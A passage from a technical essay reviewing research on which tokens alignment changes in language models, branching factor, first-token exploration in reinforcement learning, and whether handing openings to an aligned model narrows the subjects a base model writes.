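The comparison can't show whether the earlier words do this. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from what the aligned model has written so far, and it may match the aligned model's choice only because the earlier tokens have already determined it.

Repetition is a simple example. A story may name a dog Max and then repeat the name ten times. The base model might have chosen another name at first, but once "Max" is in the context, it will probably rank "Max" first at most of the later mentions. The story then has one shifted position and up to ten unshifted ones, although the dog's name was chosen only once. Words of several tokens have a similar effect, since the rest of "Chihuahua" is easy to predict from its first part. A figure such as 77.7% weights all these positions equally.

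In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a set of instructions and answers, then compared the base and fine-tuned models on translation. They first gave both models only the instruction, then added the first token of the fine-tuned model's translation. With this single token added, the fine-tuned model's choice was much more often among the base model's top-ranked tokens, and the two models' distributions were much closer together.

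The base model tends strongly to continue in English, or to continue the instruction instead of following it. A first token in the target language is often enough to start the translation. With one or two such tokens, the base model performed about as well as the fine-tuned one. Part of the rise in agreement may have a simpler cause, because the first comparison is at the first token of the translation and the second is at the next token, which may be easier to predict. But this can't explain why the base model's finished translations also improved.

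The models thus agreed closely after the first token, even though that token had changed the language of the whole answer. The shift that Lin and colleagues measured could likewise shrink later in a response because the opening has already established what kind of text the base model should write. It could also shrink because the content comes from pre-training, so alignment matters less there. Both explanations would produce the same falling curve, and both are compatible with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that base models behave much like aligned ones when given a suitable prefix.

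Translation is also a mild case, because the source sentence determines the subject and the first token can only change how the model expresses it. With an open-ended prompt, the first few tokens could influence the subject too. In a handoff, each model continues text partly written by the other. The comparison includes no such mixed texts, so their share of shifted positions could be higher or lower than the 2023 figures suggest.

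### What newer training shifts

The aligned models from 2023 learned mainly to be helpful, polite and safe. Many newer models also learn to reason, often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One common method is GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths problems. Across different tasks, the KL divergence from the starting model was much lower after reinforcement learning. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text from another source, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples and so mostly raises the probability of tokens it already writes.

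A small shift can still change the range of answers. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates and mostly changed their probabilities. It describes this effect as sharpening, much like the change from 30% to 95% in the dragon example. Another reinforcement learning method, RLRT, kept only about half of the base model's top 20 candidates. It was also more than ten times as likely as the other methods to rank first a token that had a probability below 0.1% in the base model.

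A measure that compares whole distributions avoids the weakness of ranks. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, about 0.69. The divergence between the two distributions over animals is about 0.26, well above the 0.1 that the team treats as high.

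Most positions hardly change on this measure either. On AIME problems, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero after one kind of reinforcement learning, and more than 98% after a more restrictive kind. The changes were largest on average at the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions and spread the changes over the whole response. Chat models usually go through fine-tuning, so the low divergence found after reinforcement learning may not apply to them. The team also measured divergence on text the trained model had written, so the objection about the shared prefix remains.

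### Whether the shifted tokens are really stylistic

Reinforcement learning changes the model's word choice at few positions, and the words there are mostly not the greetings and disclaimers seen in 2023. *Sparse but Critical* found function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations among the tokens with high divergence. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that reinforcement learning on maths mainly shifted logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task.

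In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a reasoning model of 32 billion parameters with models of 1.5 billion. The most common differences were in words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", usually at the start of a sentence. In chat models the shift keeps shrinking, but here the share of positions where the top tokens differed fell to about 20%, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The difference in size can't be the whole reason, because a small reasoning model's top tokens differed from the large one's much less often throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to reason is less superficial than learning to follow instructions.

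Words like "wait" are still called stylistic, and they look stylistic because they name no quantity and add no fact. Yet "wait" can make a model check its last step and find a mistake, which changes the rest of the solution. *Sparse but Critical* tested the effect by swapping tokens between models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of base model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

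Word lists also don't reliably identify which tokens matter. "The" is one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most occurrences of "the" have low divergence. A router that treats every "the" the same would not distinguish between these cases.

Even the lists from 2023 include words that are hard to call purely stylistic, such as "ethical", "harmful", "fair" and "truth". Their frequency partly reflects the choice of prompts, since 200 of the 1,000 were attempts to get harmful answers. But Lin and colleagues also count safety disclaimers as stylistic, and a disclaimer can replace the subject of an answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for a creative twist for a murder mystery. The aligned model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, begins with "I cannot" and then proposes a scavenger hunt or a writing workshop. The base model with the URIAL prompt begins with "Hey there! Here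 are some ideas" and lists ten twists.

The newer results therefore support the claim that alignment changes few tokens, but they make it harder to assume that those tokens have little effect. It is less clear how much they affect a story's subject. The token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* changed whether a solution was right, but the solution was still about the same problem. A word that changes the course of a proof may have no such effect in a fairy tale, where there is no mistake to find and many continuations are equally good.

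## The case that an aligned opening brings the aligned model's modes back

The finding that alignment changes few tokens can also support the opposite conclusion. Changing a few tokens may be enough, because a text that starts like an assistant's answer may have few likely continuations, even in the base model. If so, most of the variety would be gone before the base model takes over, and the mixed text would return to the aligned model's modes even though the base model writes most of the words.

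Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured, before and after alignment, how many ways a text can continue, and what happens when an aligned model writes a few words of a base model's text. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, changed only the first word of a response and compared what followed.

### The branching factor

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for every token the model might write next. If every step had the same number of branches B, then N steps would lead to B^N different texts. Real trees are irregular, so Yang and colleagues look for the regular tree with the same total entropy. Its number of branches per step is the branching factor:

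B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

Here H(Y | x) is the entropy of the whole response Y to the prompt x, and N is the response's length in tokens. Suppose each response has two tokens, with eight equally likely first tokens and two equally likely second tokens after each. That gives 16 equally likely responses, so H is log 16 and the branching factor is 4, the square root of 16.

The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in a text the choices are. Yang and colleagues give the example of two distributions over two-token texts. One has two possible tokens at each step, and the other has four at the first step and only one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. But if an aligned model always wrote the same first token, two texts would remain possible under the first distribution and only one under the second.

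Nobody can add up the entropy of every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. The model writes 50 responses to each prompt, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.
2. For short responses, a program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position and takes the average.
3. For long responses, the program averages −log p over the tokens that the model actually wrote, which requires much less memory.
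4. The program averages these values over the 50 responses and takes the exponential. The mean over all prompts is the branching factor for the task.

The shortcut for long responses works because likely and unlikely tokens balance out, so the average of −log p approaches the average entropy as the text grows. In tests, the spread of this estimate was small after about 20 tokens, and Yang and colleagues recommend switching to it between 20 and 50 tokens. The estimates also rose as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64, so they treat the values as lower bounds and trust the ratio between a base model and its own aligned version more.

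The top-p setting also affects the ratio. In the dragon example, top-p sampling at 0.9 lowers the effective number of choices from 1.3 to 1.0 for the aligned model and from 7.2 to 6.2 for the base model, so the ratio rises from a little over 5 to a little over 6.

### How far alignment lowers it

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five kinds of prompts: exam questions from MMLU, requests to write on a topic without using certain words, the beginnings of news articles, story plots, and strings of random tokens. The base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of the aligned ones. The gap was often widest at the start of a response, where it could be tenfold (about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version).

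If these two values applied to each of the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the aligned model between two and three. If the aligned model wrote the opening, almost every text would therefore start in one of a few ways.

Alignment accounted for about 80% or more of the combined effect on every task, much more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

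The branching factor also falls in stories. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that extends the same study, measured it on story plots as one series of models went through training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference training then lowered it only slightly, to 2.17 with one method, DPO, and 2.19 with another, PPO. This pattern fits the idea that the format of an assistant's answer causes much of the narrowing, since a model first learns that format during supervised fine-tuning.

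But the pattern isn't universal. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training lowered it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

The gap also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, most of the base model's extra branches disappear. On science and maths questions from MMLU at that setting, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version had 1.28.

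### Aligned words in a base model's text

Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model can already produce the aligned model's narrow range of continuations. They hypothesize that alignment makes stylistic tokens such as "Sure" more likely, and that continuations after these tokens have low entropy in the base model as well.

In its extreme form, this hypothesis would make the handoff pointless, because the base model would continue an aligned opening exactly as the aligned model does. The mixed texts would then have the same modes as the aligned model's own texts, in the same proportions. The arguments for and against the handoff start from much the same premise, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The argument against the handoff is that the form, once in place, determines the content.

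To test their hypothesis, Yang and colleagues used a procedure from *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024):

1. The base model writes tokens as long as the probability of its top-ranked token stays above a fixed threshold.
2. When that probability falls below the threshold, the aligned model writes one word. In one example, the first such word is "Sure" with its comma.
3. The base model continues from there until it is uncertain again.

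The aligned model also determines when the answer ends. Each time it takes over, it writes a few tokens ahead, and if it reaches the end marker, those tokens complete the answer.

The base model was Llama-3-70B and the aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because the aligned model was much smaller, superior ability is unlikely to explain any effect. The prompts came from MMLU and from Just-Eval-Instruct, a collection compiled by Lin and colleagues.

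The aligned words lowered the base model's branching factor on both sets of prompts, and lowered it faster on Just-Eval-Instruct. Most of these words came early in the response. Yang and colleagues graph the drop but give no figures for its size or duration, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between base and aligned models it closes.

The aligned model can write a word anywhere in the text, although their summary describes the experiment as giving the base model a short opening in the aligned model's style. Routing depends only on the base model's uncertainty, not on whether the next word is stylistic. In a story, the base model is likely to be uncertain about a character's name or occupation, so the aligned model might write those words too. The result therefore can't show that greetings and connecting words alone narrow the text.

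The procedure could also lower the average without narrowing any continuation, because the aligned model writes the tokens at the positions where the base model's entropy is highest. Suppose that a ten-token text has two positions with an entropy of 2 and eight with an entropy of 0.2. Its branching factor is about 1.75. If the aligned model writes the two uncertain tokens with an entropy of 0.1 each, the branching factor of the mixed text drops to 1.20, even though the other eight positions are unchanged.

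This effect should be strongest near the beginning, where the aligned model writes most often. If the branching factor remains low later, where the base model writes nearly everything, the earlier words are a more plausible cause. But the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, so a fair comparison needs the branching factor at the same position in a base model text without aligned words. A stricter test would let the base model fill the uncertain positions with its own samples, then compare its entropy afterwards with its entropy after the aligned model's words.

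### Texts that narrow on their own

Yang and colleagues examined this general decline separately by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and letting the model continue. In all three pairs of base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again. The decline also occurred when the prompt was a random string. They conclude that models, aligned or not, tend to become more predictable as they continue their own text. Alignment lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

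The jump suggests that an aligned opening does not necessarily determine the rest of the text, since an unexpected word can widen the choices again. Yang and colleagues found the same effect with meaningful surprises. In one scenario, a robot is carrying a package through a warehouse. The branching factor was higher after a report that a cart was blocking its way than after a report that all was well. The effect was smaller in more heavily aligned models.

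In a handoff, the base model could supply such surprises itself by choosing an unusual noun soon after the opening, but the experiments with random tokens can't show how likely this is. A higher branching factor after nonsense may also reflect confusion more than a wider range of subjects.

Another experiment seems to show that a text is hard to redirect once it has begun. Yang and colleagues had a Llama 8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer MMLU questions. They then kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of each response and had the same model write a new continuation. Performance dropped substantially in both cases, and they interpret this as a sign that the model had committed to a path.

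This interpretation is doubtful. If the same model continues its own text under the same settings, the new ending has on average the same chance of being correct as the old one, so the drop must have another cause. Yang's dissertation scores a similar experiment by majority vote, which may explain the drop. Continuations of the same opening share its mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors than a vote among independent responses.

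### Less rambling or fewer subjects

A more basic objection is that a low branching factor may have little to do with subjects. A base model often strays from an instruction, and each way of straying adds branches. An opening such as "Sure," makes straying less likely, so the branching factor falls even if the range of good answers stays the same. *Prefix Text as a Yarn* found something similar in translation, where a single token in the target language kept the base model from continuing in English.

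The results for random strings support this objection. These prompts produced the largest ratio between base and aligned models, about ten, even though they have no subject to stray from. A base model can continue a random string with almost anything, while an aligned model can give a stock reply that the message makes no sense.

Suppose a model writes 300-token stories about 20 equally likely subjects. The choice of subject adds about 3.0 (log 20) to the total entropy, or 0.01 per token. If the model kept only one subject but the same variety of wording, its branching factor would fall by only 1%. Most of the fall from 4.05 to 2.35 in Yang's story experiment must therefore come from something other than lost subjects.

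The same calculation is also a problem for supporters of the handoff, because mixed texts could have nearly the same branching factor as the base model's texts and still all be about the same subject. The branching factor alone doesn't show how varied the subjects are.

Length creates another difficulty because the branching factor is a rate per token. A response of 40 tokens with a branching factor of 3 has about 10^19 effective versions, while one of 400 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 has nearly 5 × 10^31. The longer response has more effective versions even though it is more predictable at each step.

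Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the branching factor, ignores meaning. An even choice between two near-synonyms gives a branching factor of 2 at that step, while a 99-to-1 choice between two very different stories gives only 1.06. They also found that its correlation with Distinct-N, a measure of how many different word sequences a set of samples contains, was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task.

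They reasonably argue that small reductions at each token add up over a response, and that other researchers have found less semantic diversity in aligned models, but they leave the link between the two measures for a given prompt to future work. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with "Sure! Happy to help." is better evidence on this point because they counted the subjects that followed, though only in short metaphors.

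### Changing only the first token

Kim and No compared the meaning of whole responses. They wanted to improve reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns little if all its attempts at a problem are alike. Other researchers have tried to vary the attempts at positions where the model is uncertain. Kim and No chose to vary the first token, where an aligned model is usually very certain.

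They define the first token as the earliest meaningful token of the response, after any whitespace and control markers, such as the one that opens a reasoning model's thoughts. In maths solutions, this is typically a word like "First", "Let" or "To".

The aligned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct strongly preferred one opening word on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The top-ranked first token had an average probability of 65.3%, about 50,000 times that of the 20th, which had 0.0013%. Kim and No then forced the model to start with a token of a given rank and let it finish the solution normally. It solved 87.69% of the problems when it started with the top-ranked token and 85.41% when it started with the 20th. For one problem, the 20th-ranked token was "Initially", and it led to a natural solution with the correct answer. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters showed a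 similar pattern, with the top-ranked token about 1,000 to 10 million times as likely as the 20th.

A change in the first token could still matter for the rest of the response. To find out, Kim and No generated equally large groups of responses in four ways:

- The model sampled the first token normally.
- Every response started with the top-ranked token.
- Every response started with the 20th-ranked token.
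- A program picked the first token at random from the top 20, with equal chances for each.

They removed the first token from every response before measuring semantic diversity, so the varied openings themselves couldn't raise the score. Choosing the first token at random from the top 20 gave the most diverse responses. Even the responses that all started with the 20th-ranked token were more diverse than the normal ones.

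Different openings leading to different solutions could explain the high diversity after a random choice of first token, but not the diversity after the 20th-ranked token, because all of those responses had the same first token. The usual openings must lead to a narrower range of continuations than this rare one does. The argument against a stylistic handoff depends on this pattern, in which the aligned model picks the opening that leaves the least variety.

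However, removing one token doesn't remove all its direct effects. "Convert" needs an object and "Let" often introduces a variable, so the next few words differ for grammatical reasons. "Convert" also names the first step of the solution, so it affects more than tone.

### How training sharpens the first token

Kim and No found that reinforcement learning made the preferred opening even more likely as training went on. In GRPO, each response i in a group gets a score, the advantage:

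A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the simplest case, the reward R_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a response has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of every token in it, and if the advantage is negative, training lowers them all. The opening word therefore gets the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. Kim and No argue that this favors the most common opening because it appears in more of the successful responses.

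But a common opening also appears in more of the failures. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight start with "To", the effects on "To" add up to zero. An opening can gain only if its responses do better than others in the same group. A small difference in accuracy, like the two points on GSM8K, might be enough. Chance could also contribute, since a rare opening gets few opportunities to catch up.

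Raising the temperature does little to bring the rare openings back. Even at a temperature of 2.0, the 20th-ranked token has a probability of about 0.18%, so it has about a 1.4% chance of starting at least one of eight responses. The higher temperature also makes every later token more random, including those where an error would spoil the solution.

Kim and No instead draw several different first tokens from the model's top candidates during training and have the model write the same number of responses from each. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average score on four harder maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.8% with one attempt per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 55.4% to 59.7%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by 3.3 points. However, scores also improved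 for other models and with another training method.

The result also suggests changing the handoff so that the aligned model supplies a list of acceptable openings and the router picks one uniformly at random, instead of following the aligned model's probabilities. The openings would still be acceptable, but they would no longer be nearly all the same.

### Routes to an answer and subjects of a story

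Kim and No's diversity results come from reasoning tasks, where the prompt supplies the subject. Every solution to a problem about the price of apples is about the price of apples, whether it starts with "To" or "Initially". The extra diversity is in how the solutions reach the answer, such as the order of the steps or the use of an equation. A model with this kind of diversity may still tell the same story every time someone asks for one.

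Whether the first token counts as a fork therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Changing it made little difference to how often the model's final answer was right, but it may be an important fork for the method of solution. The 20th-ranked token is also far too rare to be a likely alternative for the aligned model, and Forking Paths Analysis would exclude it. Such openings matter for a handoff only if the base model would choose them more often than the aligned model does.

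The opening probably affects a base model's answer, at least to some extent. Kim and No compared the base and aligned versions of Gemma4-31B on GSM8K. The aligned version put nearly all its probability on a single first token, while the base version spread it more widely. The base version's accuracy fell as the first token became less likely, but the aligned version's stayed fairly level. An opening that does no harm when an aligned model continues the text may therefore make a base model's answer worse.

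An aligned model wrote the rest of every response in the four-way comparison, which limits what the comparison can show about mixed texts. The aligned model's usual openings may lead to narrow continuations because training has narrowed the continuations too. If so, the base model could write a much wider range of texts after the same words. That possibility supports the decision by Wang and colleagues to let the aligned model write the first token.

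## Are the tokens that alignment shifts most also the forks?

Supporters and critics of the stylistic handoff agree that alignment shifts openings, formatting and connecting words. They disagree about whether these tokens are also forks, and so about how much variety the text loses when the aligned model writes them.

### How much variety an opening can cost

Let Z be the subject of a text and O its opening. Over many texts by the base model, the entropy of the subjects splits into two parts:

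H(Z) = H(Z | O) + I(Z; O)

H(Z | O) is the average spread of subjects among texts that share an opening. The mutual information, I(Z; O), is how much knowing the opening reduces uncertainty about the subject, on average. With logarithms to base 2, H(Z), H(Z | O) and I(Z; O) are all in bits, and 2^H(Z) is the effective number of subjects.

I(Z; O) averages over openings in the proportions in which the base model writes them, and a handoff changes those proportions. If the aligned model always writes the opening o\*, the remaining spread is H(Z | O = o\*), which can be far below the average H(Z | O) even when I(Z; O) is small.

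In a constructed example, the base model writes about four subjects and uses o\* in 10% of its texts. After o\*, the subjects have probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. After any other opening, they are equally likely. The spread is then 0.848 bits after o\* and 2 bits after the other openings, so H(Z | O) is 0.1 × 0.848 + 0.9 × 2, or 1.885 bits. Over all the base model's texts, the favourite subject has a share of 31% and the others 23% each, which gives an H(Z) of 1.987 bits. The mutual information is the difference, only 0.10 bits. The table shows what happens as o\* becomes more common and the base model still writes everything after it:

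| Texts that start with o\* | Texts about the favourite subject | Spread of subjects | Effective number of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model alone) | 31% | 1.99 bits | 3.96 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.71 bits | 3.26 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.97 bits | 1.95 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.85 bits | 1.80 |

Always writing o\* causes a loss of 1.14 bits, about eleven times the mutual information. A token can therefore cause little loss on average but a large loss when the aligned model picks a value that the base model rarely uses.

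A large shift can also occur without reducing the spread. If the aligned model always wrote one of the other openings, the spread would be 2 bits, slightly more than the base model has on its own. This would hold even if that opening were a polite phrase that the base model used in only one text in a thousand.

The average can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the base model starts half its texts with an opening that always leads to the same subject, and the other half with an opening that makes that subject and three others equally likely. The mutual information is 0.55 bits, over five times as high as before. But if the aligned model always writes the second opening, the spread of subjects rises from 1.55 to 2 bits.

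To predict how much a handoff reduces semantic diversity, researchers need to know both how often the aligned model writes a token and what the base model writes after it. Most of the evidence covers only one of these.

### Base models are uncertain where alignment shifts them

*Nudging* has the most direct evidence that shifted positions and forks might overlap. Fei and colleagues repeated Lin and colleagues' rank comparison with larger models and also recorded how certain the base model was at each position. They used Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions, and 200 prompts each from GSM8K, MMLU and Just-Eval-Instruct. As before, a position counted as shifted if the base model ranked the aligned model's token below third.

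For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the top tokens of the base and aligned models differed more often when the base model was less certain. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the aligned model's top token was different more than 90% of the time. Over 80% of the shifted positions had a base top-token probability below 0.5, although only 11% of all positions did. A position below this threshold was therefore at least 32 times as likely to be shifted as one above it.

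The aligned model's choice at these positions was often predictable too. Fei and colleagues checked whether the large aligned model's preferred token was among the top three of a much smaller aligned model from the same family. At shifted positions, it was in 65% to 83% of cases for Llama 2 and 58% to 88% for Gemma 2, depending on the task, but only 38% to 47% for OLMo. Agreement across sizes suggests that alignment gives models in a family similar habits. Such a habit reduces diversity when an aligned model writes the opening, but being in the top three doesn't show how often a model would actually write the token.

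The shifted positions are mostly those where at least two tokens are likely under the base model, and the aligned model then selects one of them. The base model's own texts can fork only at such positions, so the result suggests that the shifted positions and the forks overlap.

However, the choice may be between words that lead to the same subjects. A base model may split its probability among "Sure", "Certainly" and a line break, then write the same range of stories after each.

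Part of the correlation may also come from how the comparison defines a shift. Suppose ten tokens are about equally likely in the base model, and the aligned model slightly prefers one of them at random. That token ranks below third place in the base model seven times out of ten, so the position usually counts as shifted, even if alignment barely changed the probabilities. The same small change would rarely alter the ranking at a position where the base model is confident.

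The threshold misses fewer than 20% of the shifted positions, but these may matter more than their number suggests. If the base model's top token has a probability above 0.5, a token in fourth place or lower must have a probability below one sixth, so the aligned model is writing something that the base model seldom writes, like o\* in the example. A router that hands over only when the base model is uncertain avoids this risk by leaving these positions to the base model, unlike a router that hands over every function word.

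### The same pattern after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on maths also mainly changes the tokens a model is uncertain about. *What Broke & Why* (2026) scores each token of a greedy maths solution under a base model and its trained version. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the change in its log probability was 0.95. The most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the most uncertain half for 99.8%.

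Part of the correlation between entropy and the change in probability is arithmetic, because a token that already has a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log probability. *What Broke & Why* calls the uncertain positions forks, but the correlation can't show whether a different token there would have led to a different answer.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) looked for the same relationship in text that the base model had written. This avoids a weakness of the earlier comparisons, in which the base model reads text that the aligned model started. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 16 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, and its trained version scored every position. The paper marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models. In a random pair of one marked and one unmarked position, the base model's entropy is higher at the marked position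 about 95% of the time.

A token's place in the solution barely predicted whether it shifted (55% to 57%, where 50% is chance). In the chat models of 2023, by contrast, shifts were concentrated near the start. The link with uncertainty depends on how a shift is defined. When Zhang and colleagues instead marked the positions where training had lowered the log probability most, the best single predictor reached only 63% on another set of maths problems.

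Which positions change also depends on the training method. In *Sparse but Critical*, the more restrictive kind of reinforcement learning mostly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while the less restrictive kind also overrode many of its confident predictions. Supervised fine-tuning mainly changed uncertain positions.

### Shifted tokens that change only the formatting

Two models can disagree completely about a token that has no visible effect on the subject. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a preview. They scored each position in the responses to WildChat prompts by the formula

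score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

Here KL is the divergence between the two models, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. The score is highest where the two models put nearly all their probability on different tokens. Each model generated 20 short continuations from the highest-scoring positions, and a language model described how the two groups differed.

The differences were mainly in formatting and minor wording. In one case, a user had asked for an anniversary message, and the response was about to list options. The preview version always continued with a heading marker, while the stable version always used bold text. In the examples Kempf and colleagues print, both versions usually began with a message for a spouse or partner.

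This shows that a strongly shifted token doesn't have to be a fork, but the test is biased toward that result. Dividing by entropy selects positions where both models follow a fixed convention, such as how to mark a heading, rather than those where a base model's next token is uncertain. The continuations were too short to show a later change of direction. Both models were aligned, so the experiment can't show what a base model would write after an aligned model's token.

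### Shifted tokens that change the answer

Experiments on maths problems have measured the effect of putting a trained model's tokens into a base model's text. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a decoder used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, and let the base model sample all the others. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts each, this nearly doubled the base model's accuracy:

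| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| "Alright" as the first word, then the base model alone | 13.23% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

The third row separates the effect of the trained model's preferences from another effect of a handoff: always taking the top token makes a text less random, whichever model supplies the token. Taking the base model's top tokens added 1.5 percentage points to the effect of "Alright", while taking the trained model's added 5.2. Most of the later improvement therefore depends on which tokens the trained model prefers.

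"Alright" is one stylistic opening that alignment shifts and that also affects the outcome. It contains no information about the problem, but the trained model usually starts with it, while the base model starts in many ways. The size of the effect is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.61%, and the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.26% between runs. An average change of three points is small compared with the shift of about 42 points that Bigelow and colleagues required for a fork with two outcomes, though an average can hide larger changes on individual problems.

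The position of a connecting word matters as much as the word itself, so "Wait" can either raise or lower accuracy. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, and the base model 0.3 times. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain section headings, its accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. They suggest that the forced word interrupted reasoning that was on track.

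However, most of the replaced tokens were ordinary content words rather than stylistic tokens. In 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model failed to solve in 16 attempts, content words made up 74.7% of the replacements, often as paraphrases. Openings and pause words, including a prefix that starts words like "Recheck", made up 2.6%. Each solution averaged about 240 replacements, so the experiment can't show which of them changed the answer.

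Far fewer replacements can be enough. In one test in *Sparse but Critical*, replacing an average of 13 tokens per solution raised a base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from about 5% to over 14%. In the reverse swaps, which lowered the trained model's accuracy, most of the base model's tokens looked plausible, and a human reader might have considered many interchangeable with the originals. So the fact that a token looks harmless is poor evidence that it isn't a fork.

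Mixed texts can still be varied. Every mixed solution in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues started with "Alright", but 16 attempts still produced an average of 8.82 different final answers, compared with 9.42 for the base model and 7.98 for the trained one. The mixed texts thus kept more than half of the base model's extra variety, with nearly the trained model's accuracy. But most of the different answers to a maths problem are wrong, and counting them doesn't show how many different subjects a story might have.

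### Which kinds of token are both shifted and forking

The evidence varies widely across the kinds of token an aligned model might write. In the table, "data" marks an experimental result and "argument" marks a judgment that has not been tested directly.

| Kind of token | Does alignment shift it? | Does it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Openings ("Sure", "Alright") | Yes (data) | Yes for short metaphors, slightly for maths answers (data); possibly for stories (argument) |
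| Discourse markers ("However", "Wait") | Often (data) | Sometimes in reasoning (data); less often for the subject of a story (argument) |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "maybe") | Yes in reasoning models (data) | Rarely for the subject (argument) |
| Punctuation and line breaks | Sometimes (data) | Usually not in the formatting cases, but at least one parenthesis did (data); rarely for the subject (argument) |
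| First content words | Often little change in rank for facts, but a large change in spread for arbitrary choices (data) | Yes where the word is itself the answer (data); usually in stories (argument) |

The entry on metaphors is based on Fortier and colleagues' experiment with "Sure! Happy to help." It is the only result in the last column whose outcome is a subject.

The evidence on discourse markers, such as the resampling by Pang and colleagues, comes from reasoning tasks. A word that corrects the previous step is less useful in a story. Still, "But" after "She loved the sea" makes some plots more likely than "And" would.

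No study has directly tested whether hedges are forks. "Perhaps" usually changes how confident a claim sounds without changing its subject. In a reasoning text, it may also introduce a new approach, so the same word could be a fork in some places but not others.

The first content word is almost certain to affect the subject, and alignment can greatly narrow the choice of that word. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling. The aligned models' answers began with "Answer: ", and the base models continued a list of two examples, so the number came next in both cases. Alignment made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and aligned models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B would need to move 13.5% of its probability to make all numbers equally likely. The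 aligned version gave practically all its probability to 17, so it would need to move 96.6%.

Here the shifted token is the whole outcome, so we can tell it is a fork without comparing continuations. But the result favours a stylistic handoff. The number is a content word, so the base model would write it, which would restore the lost variety as long as the router classified the number as content.

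Supervised fine-tuning may shift other content words too. *The Imitation Game* (2026) examines the tokens that fine-tuning shifts and concludes that much of the change concerns "what to say and how to present it". That result comes from training on reasoning, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning for chat shifts the subject of a story.

### Measuring shift and influence on the same texts

There appears to be no published study that measures both shift and influence on the same open-ended texts, with the subject as the outcome. The maths experiments come closest. A similar test for subjects would combine the divergence between the models with the resampling used in Forking Paths Analysis:

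1. The base model answers a set of open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories.
2. At each early position, a program computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This is the shift.
3. The base model writes many continuations from that position without any intervention.
4. The base model also writes continuations after the aligned model's preferred token a, and after its own preferred token b.
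5. A classifier records the subject of every finished text.

If o_t is the distribution of subjects without intervention and o_{t,a} the distribution after the aligned model's token, two quantities describe the effect:

influence = d(o_t, o_{t,a})

narrowing = H(o_t) − H(o_{t,a})

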